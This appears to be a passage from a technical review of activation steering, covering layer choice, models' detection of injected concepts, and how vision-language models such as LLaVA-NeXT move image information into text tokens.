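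Heyman and Vandeputte also trained vectors for all layers together, and these usually steered better than vectors trained for a single layer. In a comparison limited to sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors trained for layer 16 alone were nearly at right angles to the layer 16 vectors from the joint sets. The researchers explain that a single-layer vector has to produce the whole effect, while a joint set can spread it across layers.

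Two of the joint sets produced activations close to those of a prompted model, yet their vectors at the same layer had little in common. So a vector from a joint set is a poor guide to what its layer normally does, and it may not work without the other vectors in its set.

### Whether a model notices the edit

In some experiments, researchers ask the model whether someone has changed its activations. This is a stricter test than checking whether the vector influences the text, because the model can answer correctly only if its later layers turn the change into a report about it.

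In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing and naming the concept about 20% of the time at a suitable layer and strength. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It noticed the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

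The best layer for injecting a vector differs between tasks even within a model. In Opus 4 and 4.1, two of the study's tests were most sensitive to injections at the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, while a third was most sensitive at an earlier layer. In the third test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally said that the word was an accident, but if Lindsey had also injected a "bread" vector before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to write it.

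In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) injected mean-difference vectors about two-thirds of the way through the layers of seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without special training, the models reported between 0% and 8.1% of the injections. After light fine-tuning to report injections, they reported 43.3% to 95.5% of those for concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms.

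Fonseca Rivera and Africa also repeated the training and testing at four depths in two of the models:

| Depth of the injection | Detected by Gemma 2 9B | Detected by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 35% |
| 67% | 95% | 88% |
| 83% | 100% | 77% |

The Gemma model trained at 25% depth also reported an injection on every prompt that had none, so its 44% is not evidence of detection. Early injections were clearly harder to report, but the table is too noisy to identify a best layer. Llama detected 88% of injections at 67% depth here, but only 43.3% at almost the same depth in the main test. The vectors also kept their natural lengths, so their relative strength may have differed between depths. Strength greatly affects detection, which rose in Gemma from 0% at a coefficient of 0.5 to 94% at a coefficient of 2.

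In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could tell that something was wrong without reliably naming the concept the steering vector represented. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A high detection rate at some layer therefore does not show that the concept's meaning reached the output.

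#### From an injected concept to a report

Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced how their fine-tuned Gemma model produces its reports. They injected vectors for different concepts at layer 28 of 42 and followed the resulting changes to the final layer, layer 41. The changes turned towards a shared direction, and their average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75, with no sudden jump at any layer.

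The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the change at layer 41 from the injected vector v:

Δ = Av + b

The matrix A can turn and stretch v, and b is a fixed vector. On new concepts, the prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real change, compared with 0.44 for a formula that could only rescale v. Adding the predicted change at layer 41 gave a probability of 0.503 that the model would report an injection, almost the same as the 0.502 from injecting v at layer 28. Adding v at layer 41 gave 0.326, which was about the same as adding random noise and lower than with no injection.

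This is unusually direct evidence that a vector's usefulness can depend on later layers. Before fine-tuning, the model also turned injected vectors in a way that a similar formula could predict, but towards a direction that did not lead to a report. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have redirected an existing process.

Learning to detect an edit did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals did. In Gemma, the rate was 14.1% before fine-tuning and 39.6% after. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones remained fluent. But if self-repair protects a model from steering, learning to detect the edit did not strengthen that protection in these models.

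### Possible reasons for the peak near the middle

CAA vectors may be weak at early layers because the model has not yet computed the behaviour they are meant to capture. A vector trained at Qwen's first layer raised accuracy by 21 points, which fits this explanation well because it shows that early layers do respond to a suitable vector. Panickssery and colleagues likewise found that vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 still worked when added at earlier layers. A sweep that compares trained and mean-difference vectors for the same behaviour is still missing.

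When a vector is added at a late layer, too few layers may remain to adapt it to the context. The last-layer vectors that mostly favour an opening word and the Gemma experiment at layer 41 both support this. However, this cannot fully explain why CAA vectors lost much of their effect around layer 17 of Llama 2, where 14 layers remained. The decline also differs between models. Qwen's trained vector at layer 25 scored 38.2%, close to the best, even though only two layers followed it. In Llama 3.1, trained vectors weakened soon after the middle, and accuracy with greedy decoding fell from 26.6% at layer 10 to between 21% and 24% from layer 16 to layer 30.

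Another possibility is that the model has already finished gathering information about the behaviour by the middle layers. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much each layer adds to the effect of an instruction. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one after it. A vector added there could stand in for everything the instruction had contributed. But this is only a correlation, and the nine cases are not independent, because the pattern hardly varied between traits in the same model. In the three cases that used Llama 3.2 3B, Heyman and Vandeputte chose the steering layer themselves, while the layers for the other six came from an earlier study.

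Self-repair could also weaken early edits, since more layers remain to undo them, but this is still conjecture. The clearest example of fading involved a probe direction, and mean-difference vectors in the same model did not fade.

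## Steering the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT

A vector added only at image tokens can change the answer only while the text tokens are still taking information from them. Rajaram and colleagues used such vectors to study where LLaVA-NeXT 7B uses visual information. Steering worked best in the early and middle layers, and setting the image tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected the quality of the model's writing. They conclude that the picture's information has moved to the text tokens by then. This is plausible for information about the kind of object in a picture, but later layers may still use finer details from the image tokens.

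### From one class of object to another

The pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "pizza" and "backpack". Rajaram and colleagues randomly paired original classes with target classes (50 pairs in the main text, 200 in the appendix). Each steering vector is the mean difference between the target class and the original class in a pair. The researchers added it to every image token of a picture of the original class, at the layer the vector came from.

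In one example, the picture shows hay bales on a farm and the target is "pizza". The steered model describes a picnic, replacing the subject but keeping the outdoor setting, even though most photographs of pizza are probably taken indoors.

The method helps to explain why so much of the scene survives. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two image tokens, then

(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

At the edited layer, steering changes only what all the image tokens have in common, so the differences between parts of the picture stay exactly the same. A picnic scene fits both the added pizza and the remaining field.

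Other details can survive too. When the researchers steered a picture of two lions towards "backpack", the model first described two people in lion costumes and then, with stronger steering, two people wearing backpacks. Steering a picture of a basketball player towards "lemon" worked less well. At the middle strength, the model described a person in a yellow top holding what might be a lemon or a grapefruit. At the highest strength, the description still included the yellow top but not the fruit. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often steering has such effects.

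### Why early layers work for pictures

The vectors had less effect in deeper layers. In most of the text models, by contrast, CAA vectors for behaviours were weak in the early layers and strongest near the middle. The difference is probably because a text model needs several layers to determine whether an answer is, for example, corrigible. Identifying an object's class takes less computation inside the language model, because the CLIP encoder has already processed the picture before the first layer.

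Rajaram and colleagues found support for this by training linear probes to identify a picture's class, out of all 1,000 classes, from its average image token. Throughout the model, the probes did about as well as classifiers trained on the output of vision networks that learn from unlabelled images. The class was therefore readable from early on, including in late layers where steering had little effect.

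Probes can stay accurate in late layers even if the model does not use the image tokens there. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) measured how much each layer changes the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a closely related model. The changes were very small from layer 5 to layer 28 and became large only in the last three layers. Because the residual stream keeps whatever later layers do not remove, a class that a probe can detect at layer 5 would probably still be detectable at layer 28.

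### Setting the image tokens to zero

Rajaram and colleagues suspected that steering fades because the model stops using the image tokens. To test this, they set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and scored the coherence of the descriptions. Zeroing the tokens in early layers ruined the coherence, but the damage fell steeply with depth and was negligible after layer 12. LLaVA-NeXT 7B has 32 layers, so layer 12 is at a relative depth of just under 0.4.

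If the model can do without the image tokens after layer 12, the text tokens must already contain the necessary image information. Rajaram and colleagues describe this as a well-defined location of "information transfer".

Zeroing the image tokens at layer 12 leaves them intact in earlier layers, where the model can still draw on them as it processes each new word of the description. The question's tokens therefore need not hold a complete copy of the picture. The result is compatible both with a model that copies the picture into the question once and with one that uses the image tokens again for every word. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found signs of both, since text tokens alone carried enough information for the right answer but were a secondary source when the direct route was open.

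### The problem with scoring coherence

The coherence score rates whether a description is well formed, not whether it is true. If zeroing the image tokens at layer 16 changed "a brown chicken standing on leaves" to "a brown dog lying on grass", the score would stay the same, even though the model had lost the picture's subject. Such errors are realistic, since *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models given no picture can still describe one, in text not noticeably different from real descriptions.

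This also makes the collapse in early layers harder to interpret. If a model can write fluently without a picture, losing the picture should not by itself break the text. Some of the damage may come from the zeros. A vector of zeros stays zero through the rescaling step, and attention then gives it a score of 0 instead of leaving it out. Suppose a text token attends to 20 text tokens with a score of 2 each and to 1,000 blank image tokens with a score of 0. The softmax weights are proportional to e² ≈ 7.4 for each text token and e⁰ = 1 for each blank one, so the blank tokens take 1,000/1,148, or 87%, of the attention and contribute nothing.

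The ablation most directly measures how much blank image tokens disrupt the model's writing. The disruption disappears by layer 12, which suggests that the later layers rely much less on these positions, though they may still use details from them.

### The problem with equal pushes

The steering result has a different weakness, because Rajaram and colleagues compared "interventions of the same magnitude" across layers. If the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, the same intervention is smaller relative to it in later layers, and the effect could fall even if the model used the image tokens just as much.

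This may matter less for image tokens than for text. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that image tokens enter the language model of LLaVA-1.5 with an average length of about 40, compared with 1.08 for text embeddings. If each of the next 20 layers added an update of length 1 at right angles to the stream, an image token would grow from 40 to √(40² + 20) ≈ 40.2, while a text token would grow from 1.08 to √(1.08² + 20) ≈ 4.6. A steering vector of fixed length would then keep almost all of its relative strength on the image token but lose about three quarters of it on the text token.

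The small updates in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers also support this. But neither measurement comes from LLaVA-NeXT, and the lengths of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens have a standard deviation of about 46, which is larger than their mean, so a few very long tokens may account for much of that mean.

Steering the late layers very strongly would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the original steering was too weak, stronger steering should start to change the description. If the model no longer uses the image tokens, even very large steering vectors should neither steer the description nor make it less coherent.

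### Steering at equal relative strength

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions and added them at every image token while three models processed photographs of faces. To avoid the problem of adding vectors of equal size at every layer, they scaled each vector to the average length of the residual stream at its layer, using a relative strength of 0.5 throughout.

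Their score, selectivity, is the change in the log-probability of the injected emotion minus the average change for the other five emotions. A selectivity of 9.58 means the injected emotion became about 14,500 times as likely relative to a typical other emotion, and 1.30 means about 4 times.

| Relative depth | Qwen3-VL 8B | InternVL3.5 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.26 | 9.58 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
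| 0.39–0.41 | 9.45 | 2.12 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 9.23 | 2.77 | 2.34 |
| 0.67–0.68 | 6.89 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 0.85–0.86 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

Steering still weakened towards the output, so the growth of the residual stream cannot fully explain the decline in these models. But the decline came late. Two thirds of the way through the network, selectivity was still 72% of its maximum in Qwen3-VL, 82% in InternVL3.5 and 53% in Ministral 3, and steering changed Qwen3-VL's answer about the emotion on 47% of the pictures, averaged over the six emotions. These models therefore still use their image tokens well past a relative depth of 0.4.

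LLaVA-NeXT may stop using information from the image tokens at an earlier layer, or the steering may have been too weak to reveal its use in later layers. The tasks also differ, since Xing and colleagues scored the word for an emotion and Rajaram and colleagues scored whole answers about objects. Xing and colleagues caution that their results depend on how they scaled the vectors and do not establish one ranking of layers for every scale.

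### Steering and ablation together

Steering and ablation have different weaknesses, so together they are more convincing than either alone. Zeroing a token is the same as adding −h to its activation h, which has a relative strength of exactly 1 at every layer, so the growth of the residual stream cannot explain why the ablation stopped doing damage. The steering score depends on what the answer is about, so it would detect a successful edit even if the model fluently described the wrong object.

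The simplest explanation for both results is that LLaVA-NeXT has extracted the class of the main object from the image tokens by about the middle of the network. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for one-word answers by blocking attention in four LLaVA models, including this one, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). Steering image tokens in late layers also largely failed in two models tested by *Through the LENS* (2026).

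Neither result shows that the later layers make no use of the image tokens. If these layers still used them for small details, such as the colour of a wing, zeroing the tokens would produce a fluent description with the wrong colour, and the coherence score would not detect the error. Steering with a class vector would not reveal this use either, because it changes the type of object and not the details.

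Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, measured content by removing the image tokens after a chosen layer, leaving no blank positions, and comparing the resulting caption's meaning with that of the full model's caption. They tested models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. Removing the tokens early made the captions much less similar, and the captions came close to the originals only when the model kept its image tokens into the later layers. For single-token answers, the image tokens could be removed earlier with less effect.

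This seriously qualifies the idea that the transfer is complete by layer 12. A one-word answer may need only rough information about the picture, while a caption needs many details, which the model may look up as it writes. But the captions were scored on similarity to the full model's caption, not on accuracy, so a caption that correctly described a different part of the picture would lose points. The study also did not test LLaVA-NeXT, where the transfer might happen earlier.

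The ablation results do not show whether LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions remain true. Swapping pictures partway through would be a good way to test this. The model would process a picture of a chicken up to layer L, and the experimenter would then replace its image tokens with those of a picture of a boat from the same layer. The text tokens would already have had the information if the model still described the chicken, but not if it described a boat. Questions about colours, numbers and positions could show whether details transfer later than the class does. Real image tokens would also be a much less unusual input than zeros.

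### Rebuilding a vector from SAE features

Rajaram and colleagues also used SAEs to find out what their steering vectors contain. They trained one SAE at each of five layers on a mix of image and text tokens from captioned pictures. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, and around five are active on an average token.

A single feature can steer the model. Activating a feature related to water on all the image tokens of a picture of a cannon on dry land made the model describe a moat filled with water.

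To rebuild a class vector v, they searched for a small set of feature directions dᵢ and coefficients cᵢ whose sum, v̂ = Σ cᵢdᵢ, points the same way. The search minimised

1 − cos(v, v̂) + λ × (expected number of features used)

Raising λ forces the search to use fewer features. Fewer than 100 were enough to closely match a class vector. Random vectors were much harder to match. This control is important because 32,000 directions can approximate almost any vector if the search uses enough of them. Single neurons gave worse approximations than SAE features.

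Around 20 features reproduced most of the original vector's steering effect. Features with positive coefficients were active on pictures of the target class, and those with negative coefficients on pictures of the original class. This suggests that the vectors work mainly through recognisable visual content and that much of the rest of each vector is unnecessary.

The researchers also switched the model's answer from one class to another without using the class directions, by adding optimised noise to pictures. The noise changed hundreds of SAE features, and those that changed most had no clear connection to the new answer. So an image can make the model answer "pizza" even if the changes to its activations are not mainly in the features that represent pizza in ordinary pictures. Noise that worked with one prompt often failed with another.

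### Features shared by text and pictures

Some SAE features respond to the same concept in words and in pictures. To find out how common they are, Rajaram and colleagues showed human raters examples of the text and images that activated a feature. The raters described the text and the images separately, and the feature counted as multimodal if they judged that the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth, as did the share of multimodal neurons.

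The trend is based on small samples. The appendix gives a total of 250 features and neurons across the five layers. If 25 SAE features came from each layer and 10 of the 25 in one layer were multimodal, the 40% estimate for that layer would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

The growing share of multimodal features may partly reflect changes in the text tokens. *LatentLens* compared image tokens with words in full sentences and matched most image tokens to a fitting word at every layer it tested, including the first. At the input and in the early layers, however, the closest matches were words as the model represents them in its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. An SAE is trained on image and text tokens from a single layer. In an early layer, it could learn separate text and image features for "dog" because the text has not yet reached the form that the image tokens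 already have.

### Vectors made from text

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether vectors made from text could steer image tokens, as they should if text and image tokens represented a concept in the same direction. They made one kind of vector by subtracting one class name's unembedding vector from the other's and scaling the result to a fixed length. For the other kind, they ran the class names through the language model and used the residual stream at the layer they wanted to steer. Neither kind did better than random vectors, and both did far worse than vectors made from images.

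They consider this unsurprising because text features become common in the image tokens only in later layers, when the model no longer uses those tokens for its description. On this account, text vectors fail in early layers because they point in the wrong direction, and in late layers because changing the image tokens no longer affects the description.

The poor results may also be due to how the vectors were made. An unembedding vector represents a word at the model's output, and a vector made from a class name alone lacks the context of a sentence. The *LatentLens* result implies that text vectors from layer 4 are a poor match for image tokens at layer 4, and that vectors for words in full sentences, taken from about layer 12, might work better at that layer. The steering study did not test such vectors.

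More careful text vectors did work in the three models that Xing and colleagues tested. They averaged activations over many short stories about each emotion, skipped the first 50 tokens of each story, subtracted the mean of all six emotions and removed directions that were prominent in neutral text. They then added the vectors at the image tokens, about two thirds of the way through the network. The table gives the rise in the log-probability of the injected emotion on one set of face photographs:

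| Model | Vector from stories | Vector from pictures | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6.07 | 5.34 | 0.25 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 0.07 |
| Ministral 3 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

In Qwen3-VL, the story and picture vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.24. At a fifth of full strength, the picture vector raised the log-probability by 1.85, so the direction the two vectors share, at about a quarter of full strength, would explain only about a third of the story vector's effect. The rest must come from directions that the picture vector does not contain but that later layers can still use.

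*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also reports success with vectors from the text-only language models that multimodal models are built on. Mean-difference vectors raised accuracy on questions about spatial relationships by up to 7.3%.

These results show that text vectors can steer how a multimodal model interprets images. They do not contradict the failure in LLaVA-NeXT, because the models and concepts differ. Representations of text and pictures may overlap more for six broad emotions than for 1,000 classes of object. Building a "pizza" vector from many sentences about pizza, and adding it at each layer of LLaVA-NeXT, would show whether the failure came from the model or from the use of bare class names.

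## When other multimodal models use visual information

Other multimodal models also pass information from image tokens to text tokens in the first half of the network, but some keep using the image tokens after that. By the middle layers, a model may need only its text tokens to answer a question about the relative position of two objects, yet still use the image tokens much later to name an object. The LLaVA-NeXT results, in which steering faded with depth and zeroing the image tokens after layer 12 barely affected the generated text, therefore may not hold for every model or task.

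### Blocking attention layer by layer

Information moves between tokens only through attention, so researchers can test whether a model relies on a connection between two groups of tokens by blocking it. At chosen layers, they set the attention scores from one group to the other to minus infinity, so the first group no longer attends to the second. Zeroed image tokens, by contrast, still receive a share of the attention.

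Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in windows of nine layers in their four LLaVA models and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer. They used about 920 examples of each of six question types. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image tokens cut the probability by about 60% in layers 0 to 4. A second drop, of about 21% for four of the six types, came around layer 10. A window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, so the experiment cannot place this drop more precisely.

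Blocking the patches without the objects named in the question caused most of the first drop, and blocking the patches that showed those objects caused most of the second. The model therefore seems to process the whole scene first and the relevant objects later. In the middle layers, the last token, where the answer appears, then takes information from the question tokens. Blocking its direct attention to the picture made almost no difference for most questions.

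This fits the LLaVA-NeXT result well, since both transfers finish before a relative depth of about 0.4. But blocking a route shows only whether the model can still perform the task without it, and attention heads can compensate for one another. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling one head at a time was not enough to identify the heads that carry image information.

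### Blocking attention during full descriptions

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested descriptions instead of one-word answers. They worked mainly with InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, and blocked attention to the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards. A language model compared the objects in the new description with those in the original. The F1 score is 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they have nothing in common. It levelled off at about 0.8, mainly because the judge did not always match objects correctly.

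Across 80 photographs, blocking from layer 40 onwards hardly lowered the score. The score rose steeply as the starting point moved from layer 20 to layer 40, so most of the transfer seems to happen in these layers (relative depths of about 0.25 to 0.5). High attention does not reliably show where transfer happens, since the words of the description attended to the image most in the first few layers, which contributed little. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found high attention to image tokens over a much wider range, from layer 5 to layer 26, but attention alone does not establish that the model needed the information at each of those layers.

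Kaduri and colleagues also blocked attention to the image at every layer, for one group of tokens at a time. When they blocked it for the words of the description, the score was still 0.4, because the tokens of the instruction "describe the image" had already received information about the main objects. When they blocked it for the instruction tokens, the score fell to 0, even though the words of the description could still attend to the image.

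The judge ignored attributes such as colour, so the model may still have been using the image tokens after layer 40, even though the score was flat. Kaduri and colleagues also found that words for fine details attend strongly to the matching part of the picture. Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens altogether and found that captioning depended on them into the later layers.

### Removing the tokens of one object

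Blocking attention to an image token is a different test from removing it. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that when text tokens cannot attend to an image token, other image tokens still can. Those tokens may then pass its information on. Removing the token also prevents this. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hiding the image tokens that received the least attention from text had little effect, while hiding those that received the most clearly lowered performance.

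Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), working with the same model in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the tokens for one object with an average image token, which avoids the unusual input that zeros create. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. The model also gave wrong answers to 87% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, such as "What is on the bed?" *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that similar replacements in three models impaired their ability to locate an object more than their ability to name it.

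These replacements were made at the input, so they show which tokens hold the information but not at which layers the model uses it. To find the layers, Neo and colleagues blocked attention and concluded that the last token extracts the object's identity from the image tokens in the middle to late layers. This conflicts with the finding that the last token hardly needs to attend directly to the image.

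### Swapping pictures partway through

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* largely resolves the conflict with a test that leaves every route open. The researchers ran a model on two pictures with the same question but different answers. At one layer, they replaced the image tokens of the first run with those of the second and checked whether the answer changed:

restoration = [P(new answer after the swap) − P(new answer before)] / [P(new answer with the second picture) − P(new answer before)]

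Suppose the first picture shows a circle and the second a square. The model gives "square" a probability of 0.02 for the first picture, 0.92 for the second and 0.47 after the swap. The restoration score is (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5, so swapping the tokens reproduced half of the effect of changing the picture.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, swapping the image tokens changed the name the model gave an object even in later layers, while swapping the question tokens had no effect at any layer. The model therefore read the object's identity directly from the image tokens. For the relative position of two objects, the image tokens affected the answer only until the middle layers, and after that the question tokens determined it.

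In a second test, the researchers took the question tokens from one picture at every layer and kept the image tokens of the other. The table gives the share of answers that followed the image tokens:

| Question | Simple drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 100% | 96.7% |
| Where is it relative to another object? | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Where is it in the picture? | 100% | 10.1% |

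The third row shows that the type of question does not fully determine the route. A photograph contains other objects, so the model may first have to find the right one. The prompt's wording also matters. When the prompt listed the possible answers, more of the information about an object's identity went through the question tokens. Several question types in the LLaVA study named two options, such as wood or metal, which may have favoured the indirect route there.

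The researchers then blocked attention from the image to the last token in Qwen3-VL-4B. Closing this direct route did not lower accuracy on naming objects, although the swaps had shown that the model normally uses it. The model used the other route instead, so attention blocking alone would not have revealed the direct one. When the researchers replaced the picture with noise but kept the question tokens from the original run, the model still named the object in 82% of photographs.

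InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed broadly the same pattern under swapping. But in LLaVA-1.5, blocking the question tokens' access to the image cut accuracy on naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, even though the swaps suggested that these tokens do not carry the shape. The study does not establish whether the question tokens need some general information about the image for the direct route to work, or whether the block disrupts them in another way.

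These results mean that the last useful layer for steering image tokens depends on the question. A vector that changes an object's identity could work at later layers than one that changes a spatial relationship.

### Regions instead of directions

*Through the LENS* steered image tokens and text tokens separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Instead of adding a direction, the researchers moved activations towards the centre of a region. To find the regions, they collected activations from captioned pictures, with equal numbers of image and text tokens from each pair. A statistical model then divided the activations at each layer into 8,192 overlapping clusters, each with a centre μ and ten directions along which its members vary. The edit is

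h ← (1 − α)h + αμ

where α runs from 0.15 to 0.8. If h = (1, 3), μ = (5, 1) and α = 0.5, the result is (3, 2), halfway between the two. Because μ is an average of real activations from the same layer, the size of the edit roughly follows the growth of the residual stream.

This edit shrinks the differences between image tokens, whereas an added vector leaves them unchanged. For two image tokens h₁ and h₂, the difference after the edit is (1 − α)(h₁ − h₂), so at α = 0.8 only a fifth of the original difference remains. The experiments used a plain grey image, so they do not test whether the edit leaves other objects in a picture intact.

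#### Regions with both image and text tokens

The researchers called a region mixed if neither type of token made up at least 80% of its members. They counted these regions at three layers of each model:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

In LLaVA, image and text tokens start in separate regions and mix more with depth, which fits the rising share of multimodal SAE features in LLaVA-NeXT. In Qwen3-VL, mixing is most common at the earliest layer tested. Other thresholds changed the counts but not these trends. Mixed regions made up less than 6% of the total at every layer, so most regions belonged mainly to one type of token.

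#### Steering image and text positions

For each model and layer, the researchers chose 50 regions made up mostly of image tokens and 50 made up mostly of text tokens. They edited the image tokens, the text tokens of the prompt, or both, and generated eight continuations at each steering strength. A language model rated the target concept and fluency from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two averages. The researchers report the median score over regions, using the best strength for each region. Because they chose that strength using the same outputs they scored, all the scores are somewhat inflated.

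At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image tokens towards an image region scored 1.307, and moving them towards a text region scored 1.244. Moving text tokens towards an image region scored 0.921. This last score is not directly comparable with the other two because text edits used the prompt "I think that" and image edits used "Describe the image:".

At layer 16, moving image tokens towards an image region still scored 1.261. The edit could affect the output only if text tokens took information from the image tokens after that layer. LLaVA-1.5 can therefore use image tokens past the midpoint of the network, well beyond the relative depth of 0.4 suggested by the ablation in LLaVA-NeXT. The edits were strong and the grey image had no competing content, so this result may overstate how much the model relies on those tokens in normal use. At layer 29, edits to image tokens alone largely failed.

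Forty people also rated 80 of the outputs from the two models. The median score was 1.64 for region steering, 1.43 for prompting and 0.30 for mean-difference vectors. These ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic judge's scores (rank correlation 0.73).

### Why a text region can work where a text vector fails

Although text regions succeeded, mean-difference vectors made from text failed in *Through the LENS*, as text vectors did in LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers built each vector from 72 sentences about the concept and 72 neutral ones. When added to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, these vectors scored only 0.094 at layer 8 and 0.194 at layer 16 for concepts from image regions. Bare class names therefore cannot be the whole reason for the failure in LLaVA-NeXT, since full sentences also worked poorly in LLaVA-1.5, a closely related model.

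The difference between the two kinds of edit suggests an explanation. If the centre of a text region is t + c, where t is what text tokens have in common and c is the concept, a mean difference removes t and leaves c. Adding c to an image token leaves it in the image region of activation space, where later layers may not respond to c. Moving the token most of the way to t + c also adds t, so later layers receive something close to a text token about the concept.

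On this account, text and image tokens do not need to share a direction for the concept. That would explain how the edit could work at layer 8 of LLaVA, where there were no mixed regions. The study does not test this explanation directly. One test would be to move image tokens towards the average text token and then add the mean-difference vector.

Text vectors fail in some models but work in others. Vectors that Xing and colleagues built from stories worked on the image tokens of three newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B.

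### Steering descriptions of traffic scenes

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) steered six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. They created pairs of pictures in a driving simulator that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They trained linear probes on each pair and used the probe weights as steering vectors while the models described a scene.

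To change the presence or number of objects, they edited only the image tokens, at layer 1. Steering removed a pedestrian from the description in 94% of valid cases in one model and in all valid cases in the other five. Turning one pedestrian into two worked in 74% to 98% of cases in five models, but in only 3 of 38 cases in DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving. Probes could detect the number of pedestrians well in that model too, so this is another case where information that probes could detect was hard to steer.

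The probes could barely detect which of a truck's indicator lights was on until the middle layers of the language model, where their accuracy rose sharply at short distances. To change spatial details, Theodoridis and colleagues therefore steered later, at layer 27 of 36 in two of the models, and edited the last token as well as the image tokens. Across the six models, this changed the answer about the light from left to right in 77% to 100% of cases, and the answer about which side of the road a pedestrian was on in 88% to 100%.

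They explain that the last token has already received its information about the scene by then, so changing the image tokens alone is not enough. This agrees with the late failures in *Through the LENS*, but they give no success rates for editing either kind of token alone, so editing the last token may have produced the whole effect. The success rates are also generous, because a case counted as a success if any of five strengths changed the description as intended without making the rest inaccurate. They did not test random vectors for comparison. This matters most for left and right, where there is only one other answer and a vector that merely disrupts the model could produce it.

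The researchers steered at the earliest layer where the probe was accurate and did not compare layers. Their results show that edits at layer 1 can change what a model reports seeing, but they don't show whether layer 1 is the best layer to edit.

### Differences in architecture

LLaVA feeds image features into the language model once, at the input. Qwen3-VL also adds features from intermediate layers of the image encoder to several early layers of the language model. The 2-billion-parameter version uses encoder layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. Steering applied before the last of these additions could be weakened by the unsteered image features added afterward. Even so, steering at layer 1 of this model removed the pedestrian in all 50 cases.

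*Through the LENS* links the early mixing in Qwen3-VL to these extra inputs. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their encoders, training data and language models, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Models that take in the image only once can also differ from each other. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) measured how much attention and the MLPs change the image tokens. In the early and intermediate layers, attention contributed much more than the MLPs in Qwen2-VL-2B, but only slightly more in PaliGemma. An early edit to some image tokens may therefore spread to the others more in one model than in the other.

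A third design adds cross-attention layers at fixed depths, where text tokens attend directly to the image encoder's output, instead of placing image tokens in the sequence. The steering studies described here did not test such models. The useful layers for changing the visual information would depend on where the cross-attention layers are, and an edit after the last one would be too late to change what reaches the text tokens.

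### Image tokens and generated text

Steering image tokens could peak earlier than steering generated text because text tokens read from image tokens only in certain layers. If those are layers 8 to 16, an edit to the image tokens before layer 8 can affect all nine readings, an edit just before layer 13 can affect the last four, and an edit after layer 16 can affect none. A generated token has no such cut-off because its own residual stream leads to the next word. The image encoder also processes the image before the first layer, which probably explains the early effect in LLaVA-NeXT and should favour early edits in other models too.

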